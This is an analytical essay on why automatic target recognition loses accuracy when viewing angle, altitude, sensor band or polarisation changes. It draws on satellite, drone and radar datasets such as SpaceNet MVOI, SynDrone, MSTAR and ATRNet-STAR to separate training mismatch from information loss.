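Air is fairly transparent in two infrared bands, the mid-wave band at about 3 to 5 micrometres and the long-wave band at about 8 to 14. Objects at everyday temperatures emit most strongly near 10 micrometres, and hotter objects peak at shorter wavelengths. By Planck's law, which gives the radiation emitted at each wavelength and temperature, at 4 micrometres an exhaust pipe at 227 °C emits about 120 times as much as a surface at 27 °C, but at 10 micrometres only about 7 times as much. The same truck can therefore appear as a dim body with a very bright exhaust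 in the mid-wave band and as a fairly even shape in the long-wave band. By day, mid-wave cameras also pick up some reflected sunlight.

The contrast between a target and its background can reverse within one band. In the Spring 1993 Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Dudgeon and Lacoss note that a tank may be hotter or colder than its background. Thin metal warms quickly in the sun and cools quickly after dark, while soil changes slowly, so a parked tank may be brighter than the ground in the afternoon and darker before dawn. If the crew has driven it, the engine deck and tracks are bright at any hour. The pattern in an image may therefore be the opposite of the "bright engine, dark ground" that a model has learned. This is a mismatch, since the outline is still there. Information is lost in between, when tank and soil have the same apparent temperature and the outline fades.

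Thermal cameras also tend to have larger pixels. With a common pitch of 12 micrometres, the 50 mm lens gives a GSD of 24 cm at 1,000 metres, and the car spans 19 pixels instead of 65. Results from human observers suggest that the lower pixel count does not explain the whole loss. In the 12-vehicle test, observers needed 11.5 cycles for 50 percent identification in infrared and 7.5 in visible light. Much of the disagreement between the two sets of scores came from the T-62, which observers identified well in visible light and badly in infrared.

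### Radar

A radar image records how strongly each patch of the scene sends microwaves back to the antenna, which depends mostly on shape. A flat plate reflects like a mirror, so at a wavelength of 3 cm, a plate one metre wide that faces the radar gives a strong echo that nearly vanishes when the plate turns by about 0.9 degrees. Two plates that meet at a right angle, such as the side of a hull and the ground, send the wave back over a much wider range of directions, and three plates that form an inside corner do so over a wider range still. Edges scatter weakly in many directions. The bright points on a tank are therefore mostly corners and plates that face the radar, and they change as the tank turns.

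At the longer L-band wavelength of 23 cm, the echo from a one-metre plate persists until the plate has turned more than 6 degrees, and small fittings scatter little. Ground that is rough at 3 cm can be smooth at 23 cm, so a gravel road may change from bright to dark in the image. Longer waves also pass through leaves more easily, so trees that hide a vehicle from a 3 cm radar may not hide it from a 23 cm radar.

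A radar can send horizontally or vertically polarised waves and record either, and an object's brightness depends on the combination. An upright corner returns waves in the orientation they arrived in, so it is bright in channels that send and record the same orientation and faint in channels that send one and record the other. A corner tilted by 45 degrees does the reverse. Branches and leaves scatter waves in all orientations, so they appear in both kinds of channel.

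Radar images also have a grainy texture, called speckle, which comes from the many small reflectors inside each pixel. Their echoes reinforce or cancel one another depending on their exact distances from the radar, so even a uniform field appears as a mix of bright and dark pixels. Unlike electronic noise, speckle repeats if the radar flies exactly the same path, and it changes when the viewing angle changes. Researchers at Lincoln Laboratory reduced it by combining three polarisations and then averaging blocks of two by two pixels, which halves the resolution in each direction.

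Height distorts the image in ways that have no counterpart in a photograph. A radar places each echo by its distance, and the top of a tall object is nearer to an airborne radar than its base, so the top appears shifted towards the aircraft. This shift, called layover, is what makes tall buildings seem to lean towards the radar. The object also casts a shadow on the ground behind it. For a distant radar and level ground:

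Shadow length = height / tan(depression angle)

Layover shift = height × tan(depression angle)

In a radar image, a tank 2.4 metres high casts a 9-metre shadow at a depression angle of 15 degrees and a 1.4-metre shadow at 60 degrees. The long shadow shows the vehicle's profile, sometimes including the gun, and most of that is lost in the steep view. The top of the tank also appears shifted towards the radar, by 0.6 metres at 15 degrees and 4.2 metres at 60. In a steep view, this shift puts echoes from the turret on top of echoes from the ground in front, and the two cannot be separated using one image. Steep views also coarsen the radar's resolution along the ground, whereas a camera's gets coarser as the view flattens.

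When the viewing angle changes by a few degrees, the resulting errors should come mostly from mismatch between the new image and the reference images. In the same Lincoln Laboratory Journal, Verbout, Irving and Hanes describe a classifier that compared each new image with a library of stored views. It did surprisingly badly on some target types because the geometry of the new image differed from that of the best-matching view. They corrected this by generating reference images from three-dimensional information about the targets, with no change to the radar. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists other changes that can profoundly alter a radar image: the squint angle (how far ahead of or behind the aircraft the antenna points), a turned turret, different equipment on the vehicle, and objects that partly hide it.

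### Predictions to test

If software could recover the old image from the new one, the change has destroyed no information, and any drop in accuracy comes from a mismatch with the training images. Software can undo inverted brightness, but it cannot restore a car reduced to four pixels. The effect of lost detail also depends on the classes, because a blurred image may still be sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck but not a T-55 from a T-62.

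| Change | Effect on the image | Expected cause of the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the range, same lens | A third of the pixels along each dimension | Information loss once distinguishing parts span less than about two pixels |
| Smaller lens opening, or longer wavelength through the same opening | More diffraction blur | Information loss |
| Faster movement during the exposure | Smear along the direction of movement | Information loss in that direction |
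| Different colour response or contrast processing | Same shapes, different pixel values | Mismatch, except where areas turn solid black or white |
| Overhead to oblique camera view | Sides replace roofs, and the ground footprint stretches | Both; loss where only the roof distinguishes the classes |
| Visible light to thermal infrared | Heat pattern replaces colour and markings | Both; loss of painted markings and usually of pixels |
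| Afternoon to night in thermal infrared | Bright and dark parts swap | Mismatch, except when target and ground match in apparent temperature |
| A few degrees of azimuth in radar | Bright points appear, fade and move | Mismatch |
| Shallow to steep depression angle in radar | Short shadow, more layover | Mismatch for a few degrees, increasing information loss beyond that |
| Different radar wavelength or polarisation | Different parts are bright | Mainly mismatch, with some loss of small fittings at long wavelengths |

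## The same ground photographed from different angles and heights

On 22 December 2009 the WorldView-2 satellite photographed the same 665 square kilometres of Atlanta 27 times in five minutes, at angles from 7.8 degrees off-nadir (almost straight down) to 54 degrees. The buildings, weather and sun barely changed in that time, so the differences between the images come almost entirely from the satellite's position. In *SpaceNet MVOI* (Multi-View Overhead Imagery), Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2019) added outlines of 126,747 buildings and released the set as a test for recognition software. They knew of only one other such set of images on the commercial market, so the public evidence on satellite viewing angle relies heavily on images of one city on one winter day.

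### Buildings from 27 angles

Experts drew each building outline once, on the most vertical image, and Weir and colleagues used the same outlines for all 27 views. They cut the area into tiles 450 metres wide and kept a fifth of them for testing. All views of a tile went into the same set, so no test building appeared in the training images from any angle. A predicted outline counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true one, the area they shared divided by the total area they covered, was above 0.5.

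TernausNet, which labels each pixel as building or background, was the best of the four networks. Trained on all angles, it scored an F1 of 0.62 on views up to 25 degrees off-nadir, 0.43 between 25 and 40 degrees, and 0.22 beyond 40. The other networks' scores also fell. YOLT, a detector for overhead images, went from 0.49 to 0.20, and Mask R-CNN, built for ordinary photographs, went from 0.47 to 0.07.

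Tilting the camera also coarsens the image, here from a GSD of 0.46 metres to 1.67. To test whether this caused the lower scores, Weir and colleagues reduced every view to 1.67 metres, then retrained and retested TernausNet. It scored 0.59 on the near-vertical views, 0.41 on the moderately tilted views and 0.22 on the most tilted. The near-vertical score fell by only 0.03, whereas it would have dropped most of the way to 0.22 if resolution had been the main cause.

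This result holds for buildings but may not hold for vehicles. Most buildings in the set are up to about 25 pixels across at 0.5 metres, and a 25-pixel building still spans about eight pixels at 1.67 metres. A 4.5-metre car would span fewer than three. Weir and colleagues noted that their finding ran contrary to Shermeyer and Van Etten's work, in which sharper images helped detectors find small vehicles.

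In a tilted view, a roof appears shifted from the building's base by the height times the tangent of the off-nadir angle. For a house 8 metres tall, the shift is 1.1 metres at 7.8 degrees, 4.6 metres at 30 degrees and 11 metres at 54 degrees. The true outlines follow the base. If a network perfectly traces the roof of a house 13 metres square and the shift runs parallel to one wall, the IoU drops below 0.5 once the shift exceeds 4.3 metres, and the answer counts as wrong. For a house 8 metres tall, this happens at about 28 degrees, so a network that traced roofs without error would fail on all such houses in the steepest group.

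The network therefore has to learn how far to move each outline, which depends on the angle and the height of the building. This shift can often be measured in the image, because the visible strip of wall is the same length. *Learning to Extract Building Footprints from Off-Nadir Aerial Images* (2022) trained a network to predict the roof and an arrow from the roof to the base, using 268,958 buildings labeled with both. *PolyFootNet* (2024) also tried working out the base from the roof and the outline of the whole visible building. An engineer who won a contest hosted by DrivenData argued that nobody can solve the problem without three-dimensional data, which are usually unavailable. He was describing what a network needs in training, so his objection is more about a shortage of suitable labels than a limit of the images.

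A building 10 metres tall, seen at 54 degrees from vertical, hides a strip of ground almost 14 metres deep behind it. No amount of training will let a model detect a house or truck that stands entirely inside that strip. Every view is scored against the same outlines, so a completely hidden building still counts as a miss, just as a commander would probably count a hidden tank.

Scores also depended on which way the satellite was looking. In late December the noon sun is about 33 degrees above Atlanta's horizon, so shadows are at least one and a half times as long as buildings are tall. North-facing images show sunlit walls, while south-facing images show shaded walls and long shadows. Models that Weir and colleagues trained only on north-facing views between 25 and 40 degrees did particularly badly on south-facing ones. They suspected the lighting but acknowledged that the smaller training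 set might also explain it. The south-facing views stop at 32.5 degrees, so every view beyond 40 degrees faces north and shows sunlit walls. The score of 0.22 for that group would probably have been lower if it had included south-facing images.

### Angles left out of training

Weir and colleagues also trained TernausNet on each group of angles separately and tested it on all three groups. This covers nearly all the combinations of training and test angles needed to separate the effect of a mismatch between them from that of information loss.

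| Trained on | Tested up to 25° | Tested at 25–40° | Tested beyond 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| 25–40° | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Beyond 40° | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| All angles | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The model trained on near-vertical views fell from 0.59 to 0.04 beyond 40 degrees, a loss of 0.55. A model trained on views beyond 40 degrees reached 0.27 there, so 0.23 of the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test angles and 0.32 from information loss. For the middle group, the loss is 0.27, with 0.12 from mismatch and 0.15 from information loss. Training on the new angle therefore recovers a little over two fifths of the loss in both groups. A better network might reduce the information loss by learning to shift the outlines more accurately.

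In the other direction, the model trained on views beyond 40 degrees scored 0.13 on near-vertical images, while a suitably trained model scored 0.59. Near-vertical images are easier, so the loss comes entirely from the mismatch between training and test views. Simpson's missile program also moved from an oblique to a near-vertical view. The Atlanta result doesn't explain his 25 percent, but it makes his diagnosis of wrong training data more plausible, because software can fail badly on images with more usable detail than the ones it learned from.

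A model trained on all angles did about as well as a specialised one except at the most extreme angles, where it scored 0.22 and the specialised model scored 0.27. At near-vertical angles, it did slightly better than the specialised one.

Weir and colleagues summarised the grid in a generalisation score, G. They divided a model's F1 on an unfamiliar group of angles by the F1 of a model trained on that group, then averaged the results. TernausNet averaged 0.42 and Mask R-CNN 0.78. The higher score may not mean that Mask R-CNN handles new angles better, because the ratio can also be high when the model trained on the group performs poorly. Even after training on all angles, Mask R-CNN had an F1 of only 0.07 beyond 40 degrees, so the choice between the two models should also rest on their F1 scores.

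### What later work achieved on the Atlanta images

The images became the basis of a public contest, SpaceNet 4. Topcoder, which hosted the contest, reports in *The Challenge Defined* that the best entry found 90 percent of buildings larger than 105 square metres but only 20 percent of those smaller than 40. Partial tree cover reduced detection only slightly. More than 80 percent of the buildings were found either by all five of the top entries or by none of them, although the teams had used different network designs. This suggests that the images lacked the detail needed to find many of the missed buildings. However, all five entries learned from the same images and could share the same weaknesses, which makes this evidence less convincing. Topcoder's summary includes no F1 scores, so it doesn't show how much the entries improved on TernausNet.

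Roads make a useful comparison because they lie flat, so a tilted view does not shift them from their true position. In *Road Network and Travel Time Extraction from Multiple Look Angles*, Van Etten, Shermeyer and colleagues (2020) trained a model to map roads in the same 27 views. They scored it by how well travel times along the mapped roads matched those along the real ones, with 1 as a perfect match. A model trained only on the most vertical view peaked at 0.57, worked reasonably out to about 25 degrees and then fell steeply. A model trained on all angles stayed above 0.5 from 32 degrees south-facing to 36 degrees north-facing, but scored only about 0.2 at 53 degrees.

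The general road model matched the specialised ones at every angle, within measurement error. Training on specific angles therefore gains nothing, and the decline to 0.2 is probably due to information loss, at least for this network. Van Etten and colleagues reported that scores fell by 65 percent for roads and 91 percent for buildings between nadir and 53 degrees. They attributed part of the difference to context, since a visible stretch of road helps to locate the hidden stretch it connects to, while a visible house is much less help in locating its neighbour. Road scores also dipped on south-facing views, as building scores had.

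Comandur and Kak (2020) found that training on several satellite views of the same scene raised IoU by 4 to 7 percent per class. Their labels came from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map with errors, and they credit the extra views with reducing the effect of those errors, so part of the gain may have little to do with viewing angle.

### Height and pitch in drone images

A satellite stays at almost the same height, but a drone can change its height and camera pitch within seconds. With a fixed lens pointing straight down, doubling the height shrinks each car and fits four times as many into the frame. Pitch changes both the cars' apparent shapes and how much their sizes vary. From overhead, cars appear as roofs of nearly equal size, but with the camera pointing 30 degrees below the horizontal, the same frame contains large cars at the bottom and tiny ones near the top, with some hidden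 behind others.

In *SynDrone*, Rizzoli, Barbato and colleagues (2023) rendered flights at 20, 50 and 80 metres over eight virtual towns in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained a network to assign every pixel to one of 28 classes, such as road, car or person, and scored it by mean IoU (mIoU), the average IoU over the classes as a percentage.

| Trained at | Tested at 20 m | Tested at 50 m | Tested at 80 m | Tested at all heights |
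|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 65.1 | 46.0 | 28.1 | 48.4 |
| 50 m | 41.3 | 61.4 | 52.5 | 50.7 |
| 80 m | 25.8 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 42.9 |
| All heights | 63.0 | 60.6 | 56.2 | 61.1 |

The model trained at 20 metres lost 37 points when tested at 80 metres, falling to 28.1. The model trained at 80 metres scored 57.9 there, so about 30 of the lost points are due to the mismatch between training and test heights, and about 7 to information lost at the greater height. The model trained on all heights scored 56.2 at 80 metres. Its score of 61.1 across all heights is not a suitable baseline because it includes the easier low-altitude images.

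The camera also pointed down more steeply with height, from 30 degrees below the horizontal at 20 metres to 60 degrees at 50 metres and straight down at 80. The experiment therefore can't separate how much of the mismatch comes from smaller objects and how much from seeing roofs instead of sides. Because the camera is tilted at the lower heights, its distance to the centre of the frame grows less than its height does. A side-on car 4.5 metres long there spans about 61 pixels from 20 metres up and 30 from 80. A standing person shrinks much more, from about 20 pixels tall to 3 or 4 pixels across the shoulders.

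Several features of the test probably make information loss look small. The test frames came from the same flights as the training frames, so the 80-metre model had already been trained on images of those streets from that height. The labels cover only what each view shows, so a car hidden under a tree does not count as a miss, whereas a hidden building in Atlanta did. The rendered images also have no haze. The 28 classes include broad surfaces such as road and vegetation, which stay recognisable even when people occupy only a few pixels.

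### Real drone images

Older collections of real drone images record the viewpoint so coarsely that they can show that a detector does worse from high up, but not at how many metres or degrees it begins to fail. UAVDT, a set of traffic videos, covers heights from 10 to more than 70 metres and sorts views into front, side and bird's-eye. VisDrone varies both height and angle but does not state them for each picture, so the counts by height and angle quoted earlier use broad groups such as high and overhead.

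Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise*, flew a drone at 30, 60 and 100 metres with the camera pointed 30 degrees below the horizontal or straight down. Their dataset, CODrone, has 10,004 images from five cities and covers 12 kinds of object, from pedestrians to ships. They trained each of 22 detectors on images from all six viewpoints, then scored it on each viewpoint separately. The table gives the average precision, in percent, of the best detector and an older one at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

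| Detector | 30 m, oblique | 60 m, oblique | 100 m, oblique | 30 m, vertical | 60 m, vertical | 100 m, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSKNet | 43.9 | 43.9 | 38.6 | 55.7 | 51.8 | 51.3 |
| Rotated Faster R-CNN | 39.1 | 39.6 | 32.7 | 39.8 | 45.1 | 44.6 |

In tests by Ye and colleagues, all 22 detectors scored between 4 and 11 points lower at 100 metres than at 30 when the camera was oblique. When the camera pointed straight down, 14 of the 22 scored higher at 100 metres. Ye and colleagues conclude that performance generally worsens with height, but their scores support this only for the oblique camera.

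All 22 detectors scored higher, by 2 to 9 points, on the vertical view from 60 metres than on the oblique view from 30 metres. Distance alone can't explain the gap. At 30 degrees below the horizontal, the line of sight is twice the height, so both cameras are 60 metres from the ground at the centre of the frame. Likely reasons include occlusion, foreshortening and the difficulty of drawing a tilted box around a car seen from the side. The scenes may differ too, because the researchers picked frames by hand and the number of images per viewpoint ranges from about 1,000 to 2,300.

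CODrone's scores involve no mismatch between training and test viewpoints, because every detector trained on every viewpoint. They correspond to the bottom row of the SynDrone grid. Apart from those differences in scene, the drop with height in the oblique views comes mainly from lost information. Ye and colleagues left out objects more than 80 percent hidden, so the true loss from occlusion is larger.

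*TDBench* (2025) placed a simulated drone at heights from 5 to 150 metres and asked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, whether an object was present. Accuracy generally fell with height, but larger vehicles had higher peaks: 5 metres for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 metres for cars, and 15 metres for trucks and buses. *TDBench* attributes this to large vehicles not fitting in the frame from very low down. Because the best height depends on the object, a detector's average accuracy over classes can rise or fall with height according to the mix of objects in the images.

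Tests of actual military targets are rare. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) covers landmines seen from a drone at 5 to 20 metres, and the mean detection score fell from 65.1 to 25.4 percent over that range. At 10 metres, detectors still scored 72.3 percent on plastic anti-tank mines but only 17.3 percent on the much smaller plastic anti-personnel mines. RF-DETR was the best network at 5 metres, with 83.6 percent, but lost 23.8 points by 20 metres, while Faster R-CNN lost 19.2. Scores by height alone can't separate the effects of mismatch from those of information loss, but the steep early fall for the smallest mines is what one would expect when an object covers too few pixels.

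Newer collections make better tests possible. *Fusion Meets Diverse Conditions* (2025) introduced ATR-UMOD, which pairs visible and infrared drone images taken from 80 to 300 metres, with camera pitches from 0 to 90 degrees. CrossUAV, from *Socialized UAV Cross-Task Learning* (2026), has 7,478 images taken from three heights. SUES-200, described in *DiffusionUavLoc* (2025), comes closest to the Atlanta design. It has images of the same 200 sites from 150, 200, 250 and 300 metres, but it is meant for matching places, not finding vehicles.

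Results from two heights may not be fairly comparable, even within one collection. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses footage filmed from 10 and 15 metres to test whether software can match an object seen from the air with the same object seen from the ground. Vehicles make up 61 percent of the matching samples at 10 metres and 32 percent at 15, so a drop in matching accuracy between the two heights would partly reflect the different mix of objects.

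### How far the results carry over to military targets

The mismatch share was a little over two fifths in Atlanta and about four fifths in SynDrone, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers scored hidden objects and displaced outlines. For a vehicle detector, the Atlanta figure probably overstates information loss from displacement, because a tank is low and its footprint doesn't need to be accurate to the metre. It may understate the loss from occlusion, because vehicles, unlike buildings, can move behind a treeline when a drone appears. Neither share should be applied directly to a new sensor on a new aircraft.

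A change of location can hurt performance as much as a change of viewpoint. The Atlanta model trained on all angles scored 0.01 on satellite images of Las Vegas. In SynDrone, models trained in one virtual town scored between 4 and 28 in another, no better than the model trained at 20 metres did at 80 metres, although some towns lacked some of the classes. Collecting images from many angles in one training area, adding rendered views, or giving the network a separate branch for each altitude therefore addresses only part of the problem.

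Tests on buildings and civilian cars are also easier than military recognition in one respect, because they require only recognising a building or telling a car from a truck. A military recogniser may have to tell a T-55 from a T-62, which human observers in the 12-vehicle test found easier from the side than from the end. A steep overhead view that makes cars easier to detect could make tanks harder to identify, but none of these collections can be used to measure that effect.

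## The same vehicles imaged by radar under different conditions

Radar researchers have public images of similar tanks seen from known angles. In the 1990s the US military programme MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) imaged parked vehicles from the air, and most later studies use ten of them, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, a lorry and a bulldozer. The radar worked in X-band, at a wavelength of about 3 cm, with a resolution of about 0.3 metres. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes images of each vehicle at every degree of azimuth around a full circle.

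The programme aimed to build software that would not need such a collection. The software was meant to predict how a vehicle would look at a supposed angle or with its turret turned, and to compare that prediction with the image. Keydel and colleagues wrote in 1996 that methods built on measured examples only work in the situations their reference library covers. The neural networks that researchers later trained on MSTAR images are also built on measured examples.

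### Near-perfect scores on MSTAR

In the standard test, described by Ross, Mossing and colleagues in 1998, a model trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and then classifies the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now get about 99 percent right. The test is easy partly because the two sets of images differ so little. A tank 2.4 metres high casts a 7.9-metre shadow at 17 degrees and a 9-metre shadow at 15 degrees, and because there are training images at every degree of azimuth, almost every test image closely resembles one of them.

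The tests under changed conditions are more limited than the dataset's reputation suggests. The most common test at depression angles of 30 and 45 degrees covers only three of the ten types (a howitzer, a scout car and an anti-aircraft gun), so guessing scores 33 percent, and it has fewer than 310 images of each type per angle. Another test trains a classifier on one example of a vehicle model and tests it on others with different serial numbers and equipment. Worrell, Parker and Bryant cite earlier work in which the radar signatures of some vehicles varied considerably within a class, and in which reference templates that mixed several variants improved classification. To test the effects of noise, hidden parts and coarser resolution, researchers usually alter the standard images in software. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33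 of the tests under changed conditions, which makes papers hard to compare.

A network can also score well without seeing the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128-pixel MSTAR image, in both training and testing, leaving only a 16-pixel border of grass. ConvNeXt, a modern network, still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Other researchers had reported this weakness since 2004. On MSTAR, Shaya mainly shows that a newer network has it too.

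The grass is informative because each vehicle's surroundings look much alike in the training and test images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, suggest that the height, density and water content of the vegetation differed from spot to spot. To measure how much a network used the ground, they divided each image into target (T), shadow (S) and clutter (C), which is the echo from the surrounding ground. They then hid regions behind noise and recorded v, the network's score for the correct class, for every combination of visible regions:

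Clutter's contribution = 1/3 [v(C) − v(none)] + 1/6 [v(C,T) − v(T)] + 1/6 [v(C,S) − v(S)] + 1/3 [v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

The Shapley value is a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players. By this measure, clutter accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total in eight networks. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 percent, also relied most on clutter. Li and colleagues then randomised the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground to remove one of the clues. Clutter's contribution fell, but the larger networks still used the ground's texture.

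Shaya cites a study by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent. Yet a network that Shaya trained on images containing only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings scored 98.5 percent. The networks differed, but the most likely explanation is that the vehicle alone carries nearly all the information needed. Belloni's classifier probably failed from mismatch rather than information loss, because it had learned from images with grass in the background. When the radar and the landscape change together, part of the resulting loss in accuracy may come from the landscape.

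### ATRNet-STAR

In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to replace MSTAR. The project ran from April 2023 to October 2024, including six months of data collection. A contractor used a drone-borne radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle, including small cars, buses and lorries, in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The radar recorded X-band and the shorter Ku-band (about 2 cm), in all four combinations of horizontal and vertical polarisation, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The drone flew lower at the shallower angles, which kept its distance from the scene between roughly 350 and 600 metres.

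Liu and colleagues give the size as 194,324 images. Shaya points out that this counts every image twice, once in the radar's own line-of-sight coordinates and once projected onto the ground, and the totals in the original paper confirm this. Counting each image once leaves about 97,000, still more than six times as many as in MSTAR.

The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the ten classifiers that Liu and colleagues tested. Guessing among the 40 types would give 2.5 percent. HH means the radar sent and recorded horizontally polarised waves.

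| Trained on | Tested on | ConvNeXt | HiViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% of all images | Remaining 30% | 96.0 | 86.8 | 96.4 |
| 15° depression | 30° depression | 63.2 | 47.3 | 58.1 |
| 15° depression | 45° depression | 45.1 | 32.0 | 41.2 |
| 15° depression | 60° depression | 21.3 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| Azimuth 0–60° | Azimuth 60–360° | 21.1 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| X-band | Ku-band | 88.4 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
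| Ku-band | X-band | 84.6 | 78.4 | 89.1 |
| HH polarisation | Other three polarisations | 83.1 | 67.1 | 84.6 |

The tests of depression angle and polarisation make the fairest comparison, because Liu and colleagues list 24,361 training images for each. ConvNeXt averaged 83.1 percent on unfamiliar polarisations and 43.1 percent on unfamiliar depression angles. Shaya's count of the public release gives 22,520 images at 15 degrees, so the two training sets may differ by about 8 percent, but that is far too little to explain the 40-point gap. The 96.0 percent in the top row is a less suitable baseline, since that model was trained on 68,091 images. Shaya trained a ConvNeXt on 28,800 images from all conditions and got 90.8 percent. Compared with that result, accuracy is about 2 points lower after the change from X-band to Ku-band and about 8 points lower after the change of polarisation, though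 the two teams trained their networks differently.

These small losses were measured under favourable conditions. The radar records all four polarisations on the same pass, so each unfamiliar image shows a vehicle that the model has already seen, on the same ground and from the same direction. This isolates the effect of polarisation well, but it also leaves the background unchanged, and Shaya found that a network could still identify 63.3 percent of the ATRNet-STAR vehicles when the vehicle itself was blanked out. A change of depression angle alters the echo from both the ground and the vehicle. I therefore trust the finding that angle matters far more than band or polarisation, but I have less confidence in the size of the two smaller losses. Separate experiments have tested changes of radar, which also alter the resolution, noise and processing.

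Shaya also ran the official test that trains a model on the two open settings and tests it on the city, factory and woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8 percent on held-out images of the familiar settings to 22.8 percent on the new ones. Removing the background from training and test images raised accuracy on the new settings to 30.8 percent, so the background had been misleading there, but most of the loss remained. Buildings and trees hide some of the vehicles and add extra echoes to others, and the training set was small, with only 11 of the 40 vehicle types on bare soil.

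### New azimuths

The best score on unseen azimuths was 29.0 percent, from ViT, a transformer network that did worse than most others when training and test conditions matched. The training images covered only azimuths from 0 to 60 degrees, and accuracy on other views depended on more than their distance from that range. ConvNeXt scored 26.2 percent on views from 60 to 120 degrees, 10.6 percent from 240 to 300, and 36.6 percent from 300 to 360. Most vehicles have similar left and right sides, so views from 300 to 360 degrees are roughly mirror images of the training views. That is probably why they were easiest, although Liu and colleagues do not discuss it.

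Hardly any of this loss can come from information missing from the images. The ConvNeXt trained on all conditions misclassified 4 percent of its test images. About four fifths of the collection lies outside the 0 to 60 degree range, so even if every mistake had fallen there, accuracy at those azimuths would have been about 95 percent. This agrees with the prediction for small turns in the section on radar physics. The ATRNet-STAR results extend it to large turns, but only with training images from nearly all sides.

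That 95 percent is an overestimate, because Liu and colleagues divided the images into training and test sets at random, and images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. If they treated the four polarisations of one view as separate images, about 97 percent of the test images had at least one counterpart in the training set showing the same view from the same pass in another polarisation. A model can score well on such a test partly by remembering particular views.

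### Depression angle and what training can repair

Shaya's experiments come closest to the full grid needed to separate mismatch from information loss. Shaya trained each ConvNeXt on 230 images per vehicle type, whatever the angle, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent, with bold figures for the tenth of the training images that Shaya held back and the others for the official test images.

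| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | **88.0** | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | **87.8** | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | **89.2** | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | **82.8** |

The model trained at 15 degrees lost 65.6 percentage points when tested on images taken at 60 degrees. A model trained at 60 degrees reached 82.8 percent on the same images, so about 60 of the lost points came from the mismatch between training and test angles and 5 from information loss. When the model trained at 15 degrees was tested at 30 or 45 degrees, nearly all of the loss came from mismatch. Training could recover more than nine tenths of the loss here, compared with about two fifths for buildings in Atlanta and four fifths for the rendered drone images.

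Some of this effect comes from how Shaya measured the bold figures. The images Shaya held back came from the same flights as the training images, with the same backgrounds, and Shaya also used them to choose when to stop training. This inflates a model's accuracy at its own training angle and makes the effect of mismatch look larger than it is. But even if the true accuracy at 60 degrees were only 60 percent, mismatch would still account for more than half of the 65.6 points.

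The small information loss at 60 degrees is consistent with the radar's resolution. Its 1,200 MHz bandwidth gives a resolution of 12.5 cm along the line of sight, or about 13 cm on the ground at 15 degrees and 25 cm at 60. This halves the detail in one direction, but a minibus and a lorry still differ in length by many resolution cells. The earlier prediction of growing information loss at steep angles may hold better for two tanks that differ only in a fitting 30 cm wide, but ATRNet-STAR can't test this because it contains no military vehicles.

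Shaya suggests that transfer to 60 degrees is hardest because shadows, layover and the brightest points all change fastest at steep angles, but shadows actually change more slowly there. The shadow of a car 1.5 metres high shrinks from 5.6 to 2.6 metres between 15 and 30 degrees, but only from 1.5 to 0.9 metres between 45 and 60. Layover is the more likely cause, because the displacement of the roof towards the radar grows fastest at steep angles, from 1.5 to 2.6 metres between 45 and 60 degrees. Shaya did not test either explanation.

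Adding angles to the training set did not help when the number of images stayed the same. For test images at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0 percent accuracy, training at 30 and 60 gave 71.3, and training at 15 and 30 gave 63.9, because half the images now came from the less useful 15-degree angle. Accuracy depended on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, averaging 57 percent at a gap of 15 degrees, 39 percent at 30 and 26 percent at 45. Shaya notes that the result might change with far more images at every angle. The collection has no gaps smaller than 15 degrees, so it cannot show how quickly accuracy falls over the first few degrees, which a unit would need to know to decide how closely to space its training angles.

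Retraining on new images of only some vehicles can reduce accuracy on the others. A military that moves to a steeper flight path, for example, may quickly collect new images of its own lorries but none of the enemy's tanks. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both an old and a new angle, and of 10 other types at the old angle only. When the old angle was 15 degrees and the new one 60, the network correctly identified 9.0 percent of the 60-degree images of the 10 types, compared with 22.4 percent when it had trained on no images at 60 degrees. It assigned 89.5 percent of those images to one of the other 30 types, while random guessing would have assigned 75 percent. It had apparently learned that an image taken at 60 degrees must show one of the vehicles it had seen at that angle. Shaya calls the results confident misidentifications, but measured only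 which label the network chose, not how high it scored the label. Simpson's missile program is better evidence on confidence.

The system normally knows the angle from which it took an image, so Shaya proposes comparing that angle with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. This safeguard would not raise accuracy, and it would send analysts many images after a change of flight path.

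### Pre-training on radar images

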